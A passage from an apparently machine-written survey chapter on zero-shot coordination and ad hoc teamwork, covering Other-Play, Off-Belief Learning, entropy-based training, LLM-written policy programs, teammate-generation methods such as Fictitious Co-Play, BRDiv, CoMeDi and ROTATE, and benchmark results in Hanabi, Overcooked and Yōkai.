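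Sometimes the options are equal and the agents have no way to break the tie. In the game with five equally good cards that Benintendi and colleagues use, Other-Play prevents a training run from learning "always pick green", but it doesn't give the agents anything else to agree on. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which card its partner's network is attending to before either commits, so the two can agree during the episode. In cross-play, this did better than Other-Play alone in the card game and in two larger games. But it requires every stranger to expose its attention in a form its partner can read.

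### Ignoring what a partner might have meant

Off-Belief Learning removes arbitrary signals without needing a list of symmetries. As Benintendi and colleagues describe it, the method starts from a reference policy and trains a new policy to be the best one, assuming that everyone has followed the reference policy until now and will follow the new one from now on.

Suppose the reference policy in the cat and dog game acts at random. When Bob sees the light, he assumes a random Alice chose it, so he learns nothing about the animal. Guessing would earn 0 on average and bailing out earns 1, so he bails out. If Alice shows him the animal, he guesses correctly for 10. Alice therefore expects 1 from using the light, 1 from bailing out herself and 7 from showing the animal. She shows the animal, and so will every other Alice whose designer started from the same reference policy.

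In bigger games, designers repeat the procedure, using each new policy as the reference for the next level. The agents can then develop more elaborate play, while each level still relies on meanings established at the level below.

The designers have to agree on the first reference policy, and training needs a simulator that can generate imagined pasts as well as real games. Training is also slow. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor for a single six-level run in two-player Hanabi, compared with more than 40 for a run of the method described next. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) points out that an Off-Belief agent will also ignore a useful signal that two partners work out during a game, because it keeps treating the earlier moves as random.

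### Rewarding randomness

Policy-gradient methods such as IPPO usually give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they keep exploring. The bonus is a coefficient α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Forkel and colleagues found that a much larger bonus than usual also makes separately trained agents compatible.

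They proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for α. Above it, the bonus pulls policies towards random play so strongly that policy-gradient learning leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and renaming by a symmetry does not change that policy. Agents from different runs therefore do exactly as well together as agents from the same run. These agents act too randomly to be much use, so after training the designer makes each one always take its most likely action.

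The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every history, and that learning follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The theorem therefore doesn't cover neural networks, which every large task needs. An earlier version of the paper also covered learning with noisy gradient estimates and steps of ordinary size. Forkel and colleagues later found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew it, although they still believe the result is true.

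The threshold can also be too high for the agents to learn anything good. When learning converges, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected return. At α = 8.3, which was enough for compatible play in the cat and dog game, a Bob who has seen the animal guesses correctly about 70% of the time, bails out 24% of the time and guesses wrongly 6% of the time. Showing him the animal is therefore worth about 6.6 points instead of 10. If showing it uses up 3 points, Alice still gains 3.6, which is more than the 1 point for bailing out. If it uses up 8, she expects −1.4 and bails out. After training, Bob would never guess wrongly, so the pair could earn 2 points by showing the animal even in that case, but the agents never learn to do it.

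### What compatibility costs

Agents that avoid private signals give up any reward those signals would have earned them with their own partners. The table compares ordinary self-play training with training under one of the three rules. Chirra and colleagues collected the results for Yōkai and OvercookedV2 from the papers that introduced these benchmarks.

| Task | Rule | Self-play: ordinary | Self-play: with the rule | Cross-play: ordinary | Cross-play: with the rule |
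|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever game | Other-Play | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Cat and dog | Other-Play | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Hanabi, 2 players | High entropy | 24.51 | 24.48 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| Hanabi, 5 players | High entropy | 24.09 | 23.32 | 0.32 | 21.27 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards | High entropy | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards | Other-Play | 7.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Yōkai, 9 cards | Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
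| OvercookedV2, Grounded Coordination (simple) | Other-Play | 154 | 122 | −55 | 4 |

Making two-player Hanabi teams compatible with strangers lowers their score with their own partners by only 0.03 points and raises their score with strangers by 9. The game evidently has nearly perfect ways of playing that don't depend on arbitrary signals. The cat and dog game has none, so a compatible pair has to give up 3 of 10 points.

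In the other two games, the rules often reduce performance considerably and still don't produce compatible agents. Across the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, Other-Play lowers the self-play score by 19 to 43 points, and cross-play scores remain between −11 and 62. In Yōkai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only by raising α so far that the agents no longer learned to play.

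### From other seeds to other kinds of partner

All the cross-play scores in the table come from partners that differed only in their seed. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested partners trained with different implementations of the same learning rule. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play on top of IPPO and trained each with eight seeds, which gave 176 joint policies for the game Yōkai. The versions differed in details that two programmers might well choose differently, such as the network type, learning-rate schedule, starting weights and discount factor. Among the eleven versions that played well enough with their own partners to keep, cross-play averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same version and 4.85 between different versions.

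Tests that vary only the seed therefore seem to be a fair substitute in this case. The result covers one game, one base algorithm and one rule, and the same team wrote all the versions. Independent programmers might misread a rule's description in ways that nobody on that team would.

The high-entropy rule is probably more sensitive to such details. Forkel and colleagues also paired Hanabi agents trained with different values of α. The pairs worked together almost perfectly only if both values were high and close to each other, and networks without memory needed much higher values than networks with memory. Two companies that agreed only to "use a lot of entropy" could still build robots that fail when paired. They would have to agree on a value of α, which the stricter version of zero-shot coordination doesn't allow.

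Partners from other algorithms are a much harder test. Chirra and colleagues paired trained Hanabi agents with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot. Hobbyists wrote the Will-Hanabi bot to follow the H-group conventions, a published system of hints that many human players use. The table includes agents that Chirra and colleagues produced themselves with the language model Claude Fable 5.1.

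| Hanabi agents, 2 players | Own partner | Other seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, ordinary entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Programs by Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Programs by Fable 5.1, given the H-group conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
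| Hybrid of network and program (GPT-6 Astra) | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High entropy raised the score with other seeds by almost 9 points, but the score with the human-like bots fell slightly. The high-entropy agents had all learned the same way of playing, which differed from how people play. Off-Belief Learning did much better with these bots, perhaps because hints that mean only what they literally state are easier for anyone to follow. But another implementation of Off-Belief Learning, trained to level 6, scored 24.32 with other seeds and only 14.92 with the same bots.

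### Policies that language models write as programs

The last three rows of the table come from a different approach. Chirra and colleagues used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and revising code. Each agent received the rules of a game and had up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The agents were told to earn as much as possible with partners that other agents had written independently, and to avoid private conventions. They had no access to those partners, the internet or the simulator's source code, and could test their programs only in self-play. The finished programs played without help from the language model.

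This fits the zero-shot setting well, with the written instruction serving as the agreed learning rule. Chirra and colleagues reworded the instruction for each run so that the agents couldn't rely on identical prompts. Each model wrote six programs per game. For each kitchen in OvercookedV2, the table shows the average cross-play score between programs by the same model, next to the best score from six earlier training methods.

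| OvercookedV2 kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 174 | 197 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 162 | 193 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 129 | 130 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 133 | 130 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 7 | 155 | 168 | 155 | 172 |
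| Test-Time, wide | 23 | 202 | 120 | 177 | 218 |

The scores run from 120 to 218, all above the best earlier result. The Test-Time kitchens are the most informative, because the cooks there must develop a signal during the game and correct it when a dish turns out wrong. The programs propose a signal, check whether the partner is following it, and change it if not. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the programs score somewhat lower with their own partners than self-play agents do, probably because they accept a penalty to show the recipe instead of inventing a signal that carries no penalty. In the wide Test-Time kitchen, the programs by Claude Opus 5 still average only 120 with one another, compared with 209 with themselves.

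In nine-card Yōkai with perfect memory, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play, the best earlier method. When players had to remember the cards, earlier methods scored close to 0 and Fable 5.1 scored 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games. In the 16-card game, where IPPO scored 0.0 even in self-play, both models reached 8.0 in cross-play.

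Hanabi was the exception. Programs written by the same four models scored about 3 to 6 points less than the best trained networks with other seeds. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it's hard to write down by hand how a player's beliefs should change over a long game, while a network can learn this from billions of moves. They combined the two by training a recurrent network through self-play with a high entropy bonus, and adding a second term to its objective that rewarded it for choosing the same action as a program that followed the H-group conventions. This hybrid matched the trained networks with other seeds and had the best scores with both kinds of bot. It scored 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot, more than the 21.05 that two copies of the bot earn together. But giving both sides the same written conventions goes beyond agreeing on a learning rule, because the players also share specific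 conventions of play before they meet.

The instruction to work with strangers also affected the results. When Chirra and colleagues told the agents to maximise self-play performance instead, the stronger models scored higher with their own partners but had larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. A more capable model can develop better private signals as well as better public ones, and the objective determines which kind it develops.

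### Why older models failed

Language models had looked like poor partners a few months earlier, when Hayler and colleagues tested an older generation on nine small games. In one, two agents meet at opposite ends of a narrow tunnel and one has to let the other through. The game is based on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept giving way to the other. Giving way works well with human drivers but leads to deadlock when a car meets a copy of itself. Two models that chose their actions directly, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

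Their version of the cat and dog game deducts 5 points for showing the animal, so a careful pair can guarantee itself 5 points. Most pairs of different models scored well below that. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro noted that any meaning for the light would be arbitrary, but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 considered it natural that "on" meant dog. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made matters worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 went from showing the animal about 75% of the time to about 5%, as if it expected a copy to find the same code natural. Qwen3-14B, a far smaller model, chose the safe option almost every time until it was told the same thing.

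Programs written by this generation also failed. Many assigned meanings by alphabetical order, but the order differed between programs. "Cat" was paired with "on" if the model also sorted the words for the light, and with "off" if it treated the light as 0 and 1. An agent working from a German description would also sort the animals in the opposite order, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short text, which served as a learning rule in plain English. It told them to reject any plan based on a signal or a division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this text, the models consistently showed the animal, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The text helped programs less. It also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a signal as they played, and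 they kept taking the safe option.

Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to stronger models and to letting them test and revise their programs, and both seem to matter. When GPT-6 Astra had to write its program in a single attempt, as in the older study, it still did better than the best earlier training method in nine of ten environments. Revision improved the average cross-play score over the first version in all 30 comparisons. But newer models aren't always better partners. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs did very well in OvercookedV2, but when it chose its actions directly in the cat and dog game, it showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

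### Whether common training data is prior coordination

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may not be strangers to each other. Ad hoc teamwork rules out prior coordination, and training two models on the web could be said to coordinate them in advance without anyone intending it.

In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, two opposite codes are equally good and a safe option gives a lower reward. Programs written by language models scored almost perfectly in cross-play because they all matched A with 1 and C with 2. Other-Play would take the safe option, since the formal problem treats names as meaningless. A language model that uses alphabetical order is therefore solving an easier problem than the designers' game, in which each side sees different names.

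The strongest evidence on the other side comes from pairing programs written by models from different companies. Programs by different models worked together in all the OvercookedV2 and Yōkai environments that Chirra and colleagues tested. Their average scores were higher than those of the best earlier method when its agents, trained from different random seeds, were paired with each other. The best pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from rival companies. Having a model trained by the same company therefore can't be the only reason the programs work together, but text that both companies used could still be part of the explanation.

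Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe what made them difficult. Fable 5.1 named all six, but none of the models tested could draw one exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, in which programs by Astra averaged 66 and 77 in cross-play, against 31 and 36 for IPPO. The programs' scores therefore probably don't come from memorized solutions. They more likely come from a general sense of what a sensible cook would do, which people also use when they cook with strangers.

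Common data is also not enough to produce agreement. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 language models solve small mazes, first alone and then with an identical copy. In pairs, each copy saw only half of the map, and the two had to agree on every move by talking freely. To check whether splitting the map caused any difficulty, they also gave both halves to a single model. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone, including many that solved the mazes almost perfectly by themselves.

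In one failed attempt, one copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. The copies had the same weights, and so the same training data, and they could have asked each other. But that training left both orders possible, and the copies picked different ones.

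The models in that study are now old and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but what helped them is still of interest. When the stronger model o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 out of 1 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. In its opening message to a copy of itself, o3 had defined a coordinate system, given its position and asked for the information it lacked. A single opening message from o3 also improved the results of two weaker models that then finished the maze without it. Bringing o3 in later helped less, apparently because it tended to adopt the vague style of the conversation so far.

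Common text can also suggest two different answers. Hayler and colleagues offered models a set of levers in which one paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow next to it. The models could have coordinated on either. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, and the other models sometimes chose one and sometimes the other.

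Common training data is therefore best treated as a partial convention, which helps to the extent that the partner shares it and interprets it the same way. The Hanabi results fit this view. When Chirra and colleagues questioned models about the H-group conventions, the models earned 83% to 89% of the available points. Even without a copy of those conventions, the programs written by Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while Off-Belief agents, which are not trained on any text, scored 5.19. The difference probably comes partly from skill at working with strangers and partly from having seen the bot's conventions in training.

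## Choosing the teammates an agent trains with

When Company A trains all three robots, each robot practises with the partners it will later work with. A robot that will join Company B's team can't do this, so it is trained to perform well on average across the teammates it might meet. Somebody has to supply those teammates before training can start. If they all grip the long sides of the box, the robot will learn only to do the same.

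Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, treat this as an optimisation problem of its own. Let π*(Γ) be the policy that earns the highest average return with a set of training teammates Γ. The designer then looks for

max E[J(π*(Γ), τ)] over Γ, with τ drawn from the teammates the agent will meet in use.

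Ideally, an agent would train with the teammates it will later meet, but its designer doesn't know who they will be. Early researchers asked experts to write plausible teammates by hand, which works only if the experts know how teammates are likely to behave. Models of human play, like those of Carroll and colleagues, need a lot of data from people.

### Joint training as a source of teammates

Most recent methods take their teammates from fully cooperative learning. A joint training run produces a team whose members work well together. The designer then freezes the team's policies, replaces one member with the controlled agent and trains that agent. The arbitrary conventions that make jointly trained agents bad partners for strangers are useful here, because each run can give the controlled agent different conventions to practise with.

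Ad hoc teamwork therefore needs joint training to produce practice partners, and usually test partners too, which is why the software library *JaxAHT* (2026) includes IPPO. Ad hoc training can also help with a known teammate. In some of the library's tests, agents trained with many teammates worked better with a particular one than an agent trained for that teammate alone.

### Fictitious Co-Play

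Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced one of the simplest methods, Fictitious Co-Play. The designer trains n agents by self-play from different seeds and saves a copy of each at three points: before training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end. The designer then freezes all the copies and trains the controlled agent for

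max (1/3n) Σ [J(π, startᵢ) + J(π, halfᵢ) + J(π, finalᵢ)] over π, summed over the n runs.

Strouse and colleagues used 32 training runs and kept three saved copies of the agent from each, which gave 96 partners. Agents trained from different random seeds learn different conventions, and copies saved at different points in a run vary in skill without any extra training.

The saved copies mattered a great deal. The table shows the average number of soups that pairs delivered in a 540-step Overcooked episode.

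| Test partner | Trained with finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks | Partners from all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| New self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

The result in the last row is expected, since the agent had practised with untrained partners. The gain with the model of human play is more interesting. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stand still much of the time, as beginner partners often do and expert self-play partners seldom do. An agent that has practised with beginners has therefore seen more of the situations that people create.

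In a study with 114 people, each person played 20 one-minute episodes with a changing series of agents. People delivered more soups with Fictitious Co-Play agents than with self-play agents or agents trained with a model of human play. They also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners. These agents used the two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while agents trained by the other methods strongly favoured one pot.

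The method's weakness is that it finds conventions by chance. The signalling game that Ni and colleagues use has 24 possible codes. If every code were equally likely, 32 runs would miss about six of them on average, and they would miss more if training favoured some codes. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games may need an unrealistically large population.

A bigger population can also be harder to learn from. Ni and colleagues point out that a single policy trained with everyone may learn one fixed strategy that does tolerably with every partner, because learning to adapt is harder. In their signalling game, such an agent struggled more as the pool grew. They did better by grouping partners that do well in cross-play, training a specialist for each group, and having the agent infer which group a new partner resembles.

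### Rewarding teammates for being incompatible

A designer can also reward teammates for differing from one another, but some differences don't change the agent's best response. Rahman and colleagues call these differences superficial. In a task they describe, two agents earn a reward by going to the same landmark, either A or B. Teammates that take ten winding routes to A look very different, but the best response to all of them is to go to A. Two teammates, one heading for A and the other for B, would teach the agent more.

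Their method, BRDiv (short for Best-Response Diversity), measures diversity by returns. It trains K teammates together with a best response bₖ for each teammate τₖ, and arranges the returns of all the pairings in a cross-play matrix. Each teammate is rewarded for a high score with its own best response and a low score with everyone else's:

max w J(τₖ, bₖ) − v Σ J(τₖ, bⱼ) over τₖ, summed over all j ≠ k.

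Jing and colleagues set w to 2 and v to 0.5. Suppose two teammates in the grip game both always grip the long sides. Each earns 100 with its own best response and 100 with the other teammate's, so its objective is 2 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 150. If one of them switches to the short sides, the cross-play return falls to 0 and both objectives rise to 200. Training therefore pushes the teammates towards different conventions.

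The second term also rewards a teammate for sabotaging play with partners other than its own best response. Suppose the other teammate's best response has learned to copy its partner's grip and so earns 95 with the long-side robot. This lowers the long-side robot's objective to 152.5. The robot can get back to 200 by adopting a secret handshake, refusing to lift anything unless its partner taps the box before the first lift. Its own best response learns to tap, while every other partner earns nothing with it.

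Researchers call this self-sabotage. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Hanabi, where a self-sabotaging teammate plays unplayable cards. A controlled agent learns very little from such a teammate, because once the agent has missed the handshake, no action earns a reward.

CoMeDi, a method by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, makes sabotage expensive. It trains teammates one at a time, and each new teammate τₖ has three goals, which *JaxAHT* describes in words. In symbols, training looks for

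max J(τₖ, τₖ) − αX(τₖ) + βM(τₖ) over τₖ,

where X is the return with earlier teammates, M is the return in mixed play, and α and β are weights. In mixed play, the new teammate starts an episode with an earlier one, and at a random moment its own partner takes over. A robot that stops lifting after a missed tap now loses part of M, because its own partner may arrive at the next step and find it on strike. It can still prefer the long sides, so the conventions stay distinct.

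### Finding the partners an agent handles worst

BRDiv and CoMeDi complete their populations before the controlled agent starts to learn, so neither can respond to what that agent finds difficult. ROTATE alternates between the two jobs. It trains a new teammate that exposes a weakness in the current agent, then trains the agent to fix the weakness, and repeats. The measure of weakness is cooperative regret, the return that the agent loses compared with a best response b(τ):

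C(π, τ) = J(b(τ), τ) − J(π, τ).

The overall problem is

min over π of max over τ of C(π, τ),

where τ must be competent, meaning that some partner can reach a set return with it. For a fixed set of teammates, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average return, since the agent's policy doesn't affect the first term.

The competence condition is necessary because high regret can come from a bad teammate. Wang and colleagues show this with a small game.

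| | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent always plays B. Its regret is 0 with a teammate that plays X and 1 with a teammate that plays Y, so a search for the highest regret chooses Y, although no agent can earn more than 1 with that teammate. Adding λ times the best response's return to the regret gives 5λ for X and 1 + λ for Y, so the search chooses X if λ is above 0.25.

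Even a teammate that is competent at the start of an episode can become useless later. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that shuts down for good if anyone comes too close. Its best response keeps its distance and scores well, but any other partner may soon be stuck in a blocked kitchen. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the middle of episodes too. Let C(s) be the regret from state s onward and B(s) the return that a best response could still earn from there. Each new teammate's training maximises

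2E₁[C(s)] + λ₁E₂[B(s)] + λ₂E₃[B(s)].

E₂ averages over the states the teammate reaches when paired with the controlled agent. E₃ averages over the states the teammate reaches when paired with its best response, and E₁ averages over both in equal parts. The chef now loses B(s) in every episode that ends in a shutdown.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a five-step game in which either player could end the episode with a reward of −1. Teammates trained to maximise regret only from the start of the episode were almost certain to end it this way in more than a third of the game's 341 possible situations, whereas ROTATE's teammates almost never did.

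ROTATE stores every teammate it generates and trains the agent with all of them equally often. Concentrating on the hardest ones could waste training, because some regret is unavoidable. For example, if two agents must fetch different objects at the same moment, no policy can choose correctly with both a teammate that always takes the first object and one that always takes the second.

ROTATE had the highest average score on five of six tasks, each tested with 9 to 13 new teammates. The exception was the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook has everything it needs to make soup. An agent trained with teammates that minimised its return did best there, probably because it had learned to work alone. In another kitchen, Counter Circuit, intermediate competence weights worked best, because practice with very cooperative teammates raised training scores but prepared the agent less well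 for new ones. In the foraging task, the more cooperative the practice teammates were, the better the results.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the cook

A rival approach leaves the partner alone and varies the environment. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a single self-play agent in a large number of automatically generated kitchens. Their objective is

max E[J(π, π; m)] over π, with m drawn from the generated environments.

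An agent that faces a new kitchen every episode can't memorise one route or always use the same pot. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in varied kitchens was enough to make an agent coordinate better with unfamiliar people, although it had only practised with itself. The result fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that much of the cross-play gap in the original Overcooked comes from unfamiliar situations.

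In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained self-play agents across generated environments, saved copies at several stages as in Fictitious Co-Play, and then trained a new agent for

max E[J(π, τ; m)] over π, with both τ and m varying.

Jha and colleagues had tried such a combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, predicting the next state of the kitchen. That state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict it well. Cross-play scores fell clearly when they removed this task.

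In a simple foraging game, two agents earn a reward by meeting at one of two goals. Agents trained with ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals were in new places. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method could handle new places but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Varying the environment evidently doesn't stop agents from forming conventions.

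In Overcooked, the combined method had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, even though it had never trained agents in them and most of the other methods had. The methods that train in one kitchen at a time failed in 100 other new kitchens. Zhang and colleagues also recruited 73 people, who each played a 200-step game with an agent from each of six methods, in one of two standard kitchens. The combined method again scored highest, and people rated its agents the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

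The partners used for this result weren't unusually diverse. They scored 0.30 on a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same situation, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Some of CoMeDi's extra diversity may have been superficial in Rahman and colleagues' sense, or the varied kitchens and the prediction task may have mattered more than partner diversity.

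Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a way to vary the environment without building new ones. They give partners a penalty for entering certain states:

r′ = r − α if the next state is blocked, and r′ = r otherwise.

In practice, the penalty grows as a partner gets closer to a blocked state. A cook that must avoid one square learns a different route from a cook that must avoid another, and the controlled agent practises with both, as well as with copies of itself. The controlled agent receives the ordinary reward and is never told which states are blocked. The table gives cross-play scores.

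| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Fictitious Co-Play | Generated kitchens | Blocked states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play beat generated kitchens in three of the four, despite training for 30 million steps compared with 3 billion for generated kitchens. The comparison may put generated kitchens at a disadvantage, since that method has to prepare a single agent for all layouts. It may also favor blocked states, because Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each environment.

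The difference was largest in a task where four agents must reach four different destinations, which they can divide in 24 ways. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play but 236 in cross-play, while those trained with blocked states scored 982 and 957. In a test with 40 people, agents trained with blocked states had the highest scores in all five kitchens.

### Scoring an agent fairly

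To test whether this training worked, researchers need teammates the agent has not trained with, so they usually hold out a population of them. The agent's average return with these teammates can be misleading because some teammates are better than others. Suppose the best possible score is 50 with a slow cook and 200 with a fast one. Agent P scores 40 with the slow cook and 80 with the fast one, while agent Q scores 10 and 120. Q has the higher average, 65 against 60, even though it scores only 10 of a possible 50 with the slow cook.

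A common remedy is to divide each return by what a best response would earn with the same teammate:

normalised return = (1/K) Σ J(π, τₖ) / J(b(τₖ), τₖ), summed over the K test teammates.

P now scores (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6 and Q scores (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. In most tasks nobody can calculate the best response exactly, so researchers train one and use its return as an estimate. If the estimate is too low, every agent looks better than it is.

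When the future partners are people, researchers often test agents with human proxies, which are programs trained on records of human play. For Hanabi, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, or AH2AC2 (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), provides proxies trained on about 100,000 human games. *JaxAHT* describes them as the gold standard. Researchers can access them only through an evaluation interface, which makes it hard to train an agent with the same proxies used to test it. Unlike people, a proxy with fixed habits can't learn to work around a partner's quirks.

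### Many methods, one set of tests

Studies of new training methods have mostly used their own test teammates and settings, so their results are hard to compare. *JaxAHT*, released in September 2026, provides common versions of the main methods and a common suite of test teammates. It also makes large experiments much faster: training 300 agents with LIAM, which learns a model of its teammates, took 126 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 202 hours with older code.

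The suite covers three environments. For each, it includes the teammates in the table and agents trained with IPPO, BRDiv, LBRDiv (a variant of BRDiv), and CoMeDi.

| Environment | Hand-written teammates | Teammates based on human play |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 12 strategies, such as taking the nearest food or waiting for the partner to commit | A policy trained to stay close to human play, from 1,299 games |
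| Overcooked | Cooks that handle only onions, only plates, or the whole job | Imitations of the people Carroll and colleagues recorded |
| Hanabi | Eight rule-based players, some cautious and some reckless | None of its own; it refers researchers to AH2AC2 |

The benchmark used five tasks: foraging on a small and a large grid, the Cramped Room and Coordination Ring kitchens, and a reduced Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. For each method and task, the researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings and used a separate group of validation teammates to choose the best. They then trained each method from five seeds. Every method that generates teammates had a total budget of 195 million steps, or 390 million in Coordination Ring, which included training the controlled agent.

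ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest methods overall, and each came first on at least one task. ROTATE therefore won at most three of the five tasks, compared with five of six in the paper that introduced it. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well for a 2021 method whose weaknesses had inspired several of its successors. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing budgets less strictly. Changing only a method's settings also changed its score widely, so a new method can easily look better than an old one that nobody has tuned as carefully.

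The benchmark also compared three ways of training the controlled agent, using partners from Fictitious Co-Play and from CoMeDi. The three were ordinary PPO with a memory, and LIAM and MeLIBA, which add an explicit model of the teammate. All three did about equally well in foraging, but LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO in the reduced Hanabi. Modeling the teammate helped only in Overcooked, where MeLIBA clearly beat PPO in both kitchens and LIAM clearly beat it in one.

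The likely reason is that cooks divide the work into roles. An agent should fetch plates if its partner carries onions, and carry onions if its partner fetches plates, so mistaking the partner's role hurts performance. Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that a memory may be enough elsewhere, in which case the additional training goal can interfere with earning reward.

Some of the ad hoc agents earned higher returns than the researchers' best-response estimates. To make these estimates, the researchers trained a PPO agent for each test teammate, tried all of these agents with all the teammates, and took the highest return with each teammate. They attributed the ad hoc agents' higher returns to experience with many partners, which can teach skills that are hard to discover with one difficult partner. The ad hoc agents also trained for longer, at least 30 million steps against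 10 million for each best response, which may explain part of the difference.

For the benchmark itself, the researchers raised the estimates to the highest returns they had seen. The problem is more serious for BRDiv and ROTATE, which use learned best responses during training. If ROTATE underestimates what a best response could earn with a teammate, it also underestimates the agent's regret and may pass over a teammate worth practising with. Wang and colleagues found errors in ROTATE's best responses, but no consistent bias in either direction. *JaxAHT* proposes starting the search for a best response from an agent that already works well with many partners, which its researchers had not seen anyone try.

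### When future partners are unlike the test partners

Researchers choose the held-out teammates used for testing, and these may not resemble the partners the agent will meet in use. In *JaxAHT*, many of the test teammates come from the same algorithms that supply training partners. Wang and colleagues noticed that Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test teammates trained by IPPO, probably because it had trained with very similar partners. Testing with fewer such teammates could change the ranking of methods, and Company B's robots might not behave like any of the test teammates.

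Generated populations can miss strategies that people use. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes GAMMA, a method that learns a model of partner behaviour from recorded games and samples new partners from it. In one experiment, the recordings came from a CoMeDi population, and neither CoMeDi's agents nor GAMMA's learned any strategy that involved tomatoes. Both did poorly with people, although GAMMA did somewhat better. Testing with held-out members of the same population would probably not have revealed the problem, because they would not have used tomatoes either.

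Training for the worst case is a partial answer. An agent with no regret towards any competent teammate would do well with Company B's robots, whatever they were like. But such an agent often can't exist, and a generator can only search among the conventions its training discovers. For example, reinforcement learning is unlikely to discover on its own the H-group conventions that many human Hanabi players follow.

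The tests with people are more encouraging. In each of three studies, by Strouse et al., Zhang et al. and Kang et al., the method that did best with artificial test partners also did best with people. All three used short games of Overcooked, mostly in the same few kitchens, so they are weak evidence about teamwork in warehouses or on roads. Human data can still help. In the experiments with GAMMA, the agents that did best with people had trained with simulated partners chosen using records of human games.

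## Teams whose size changes

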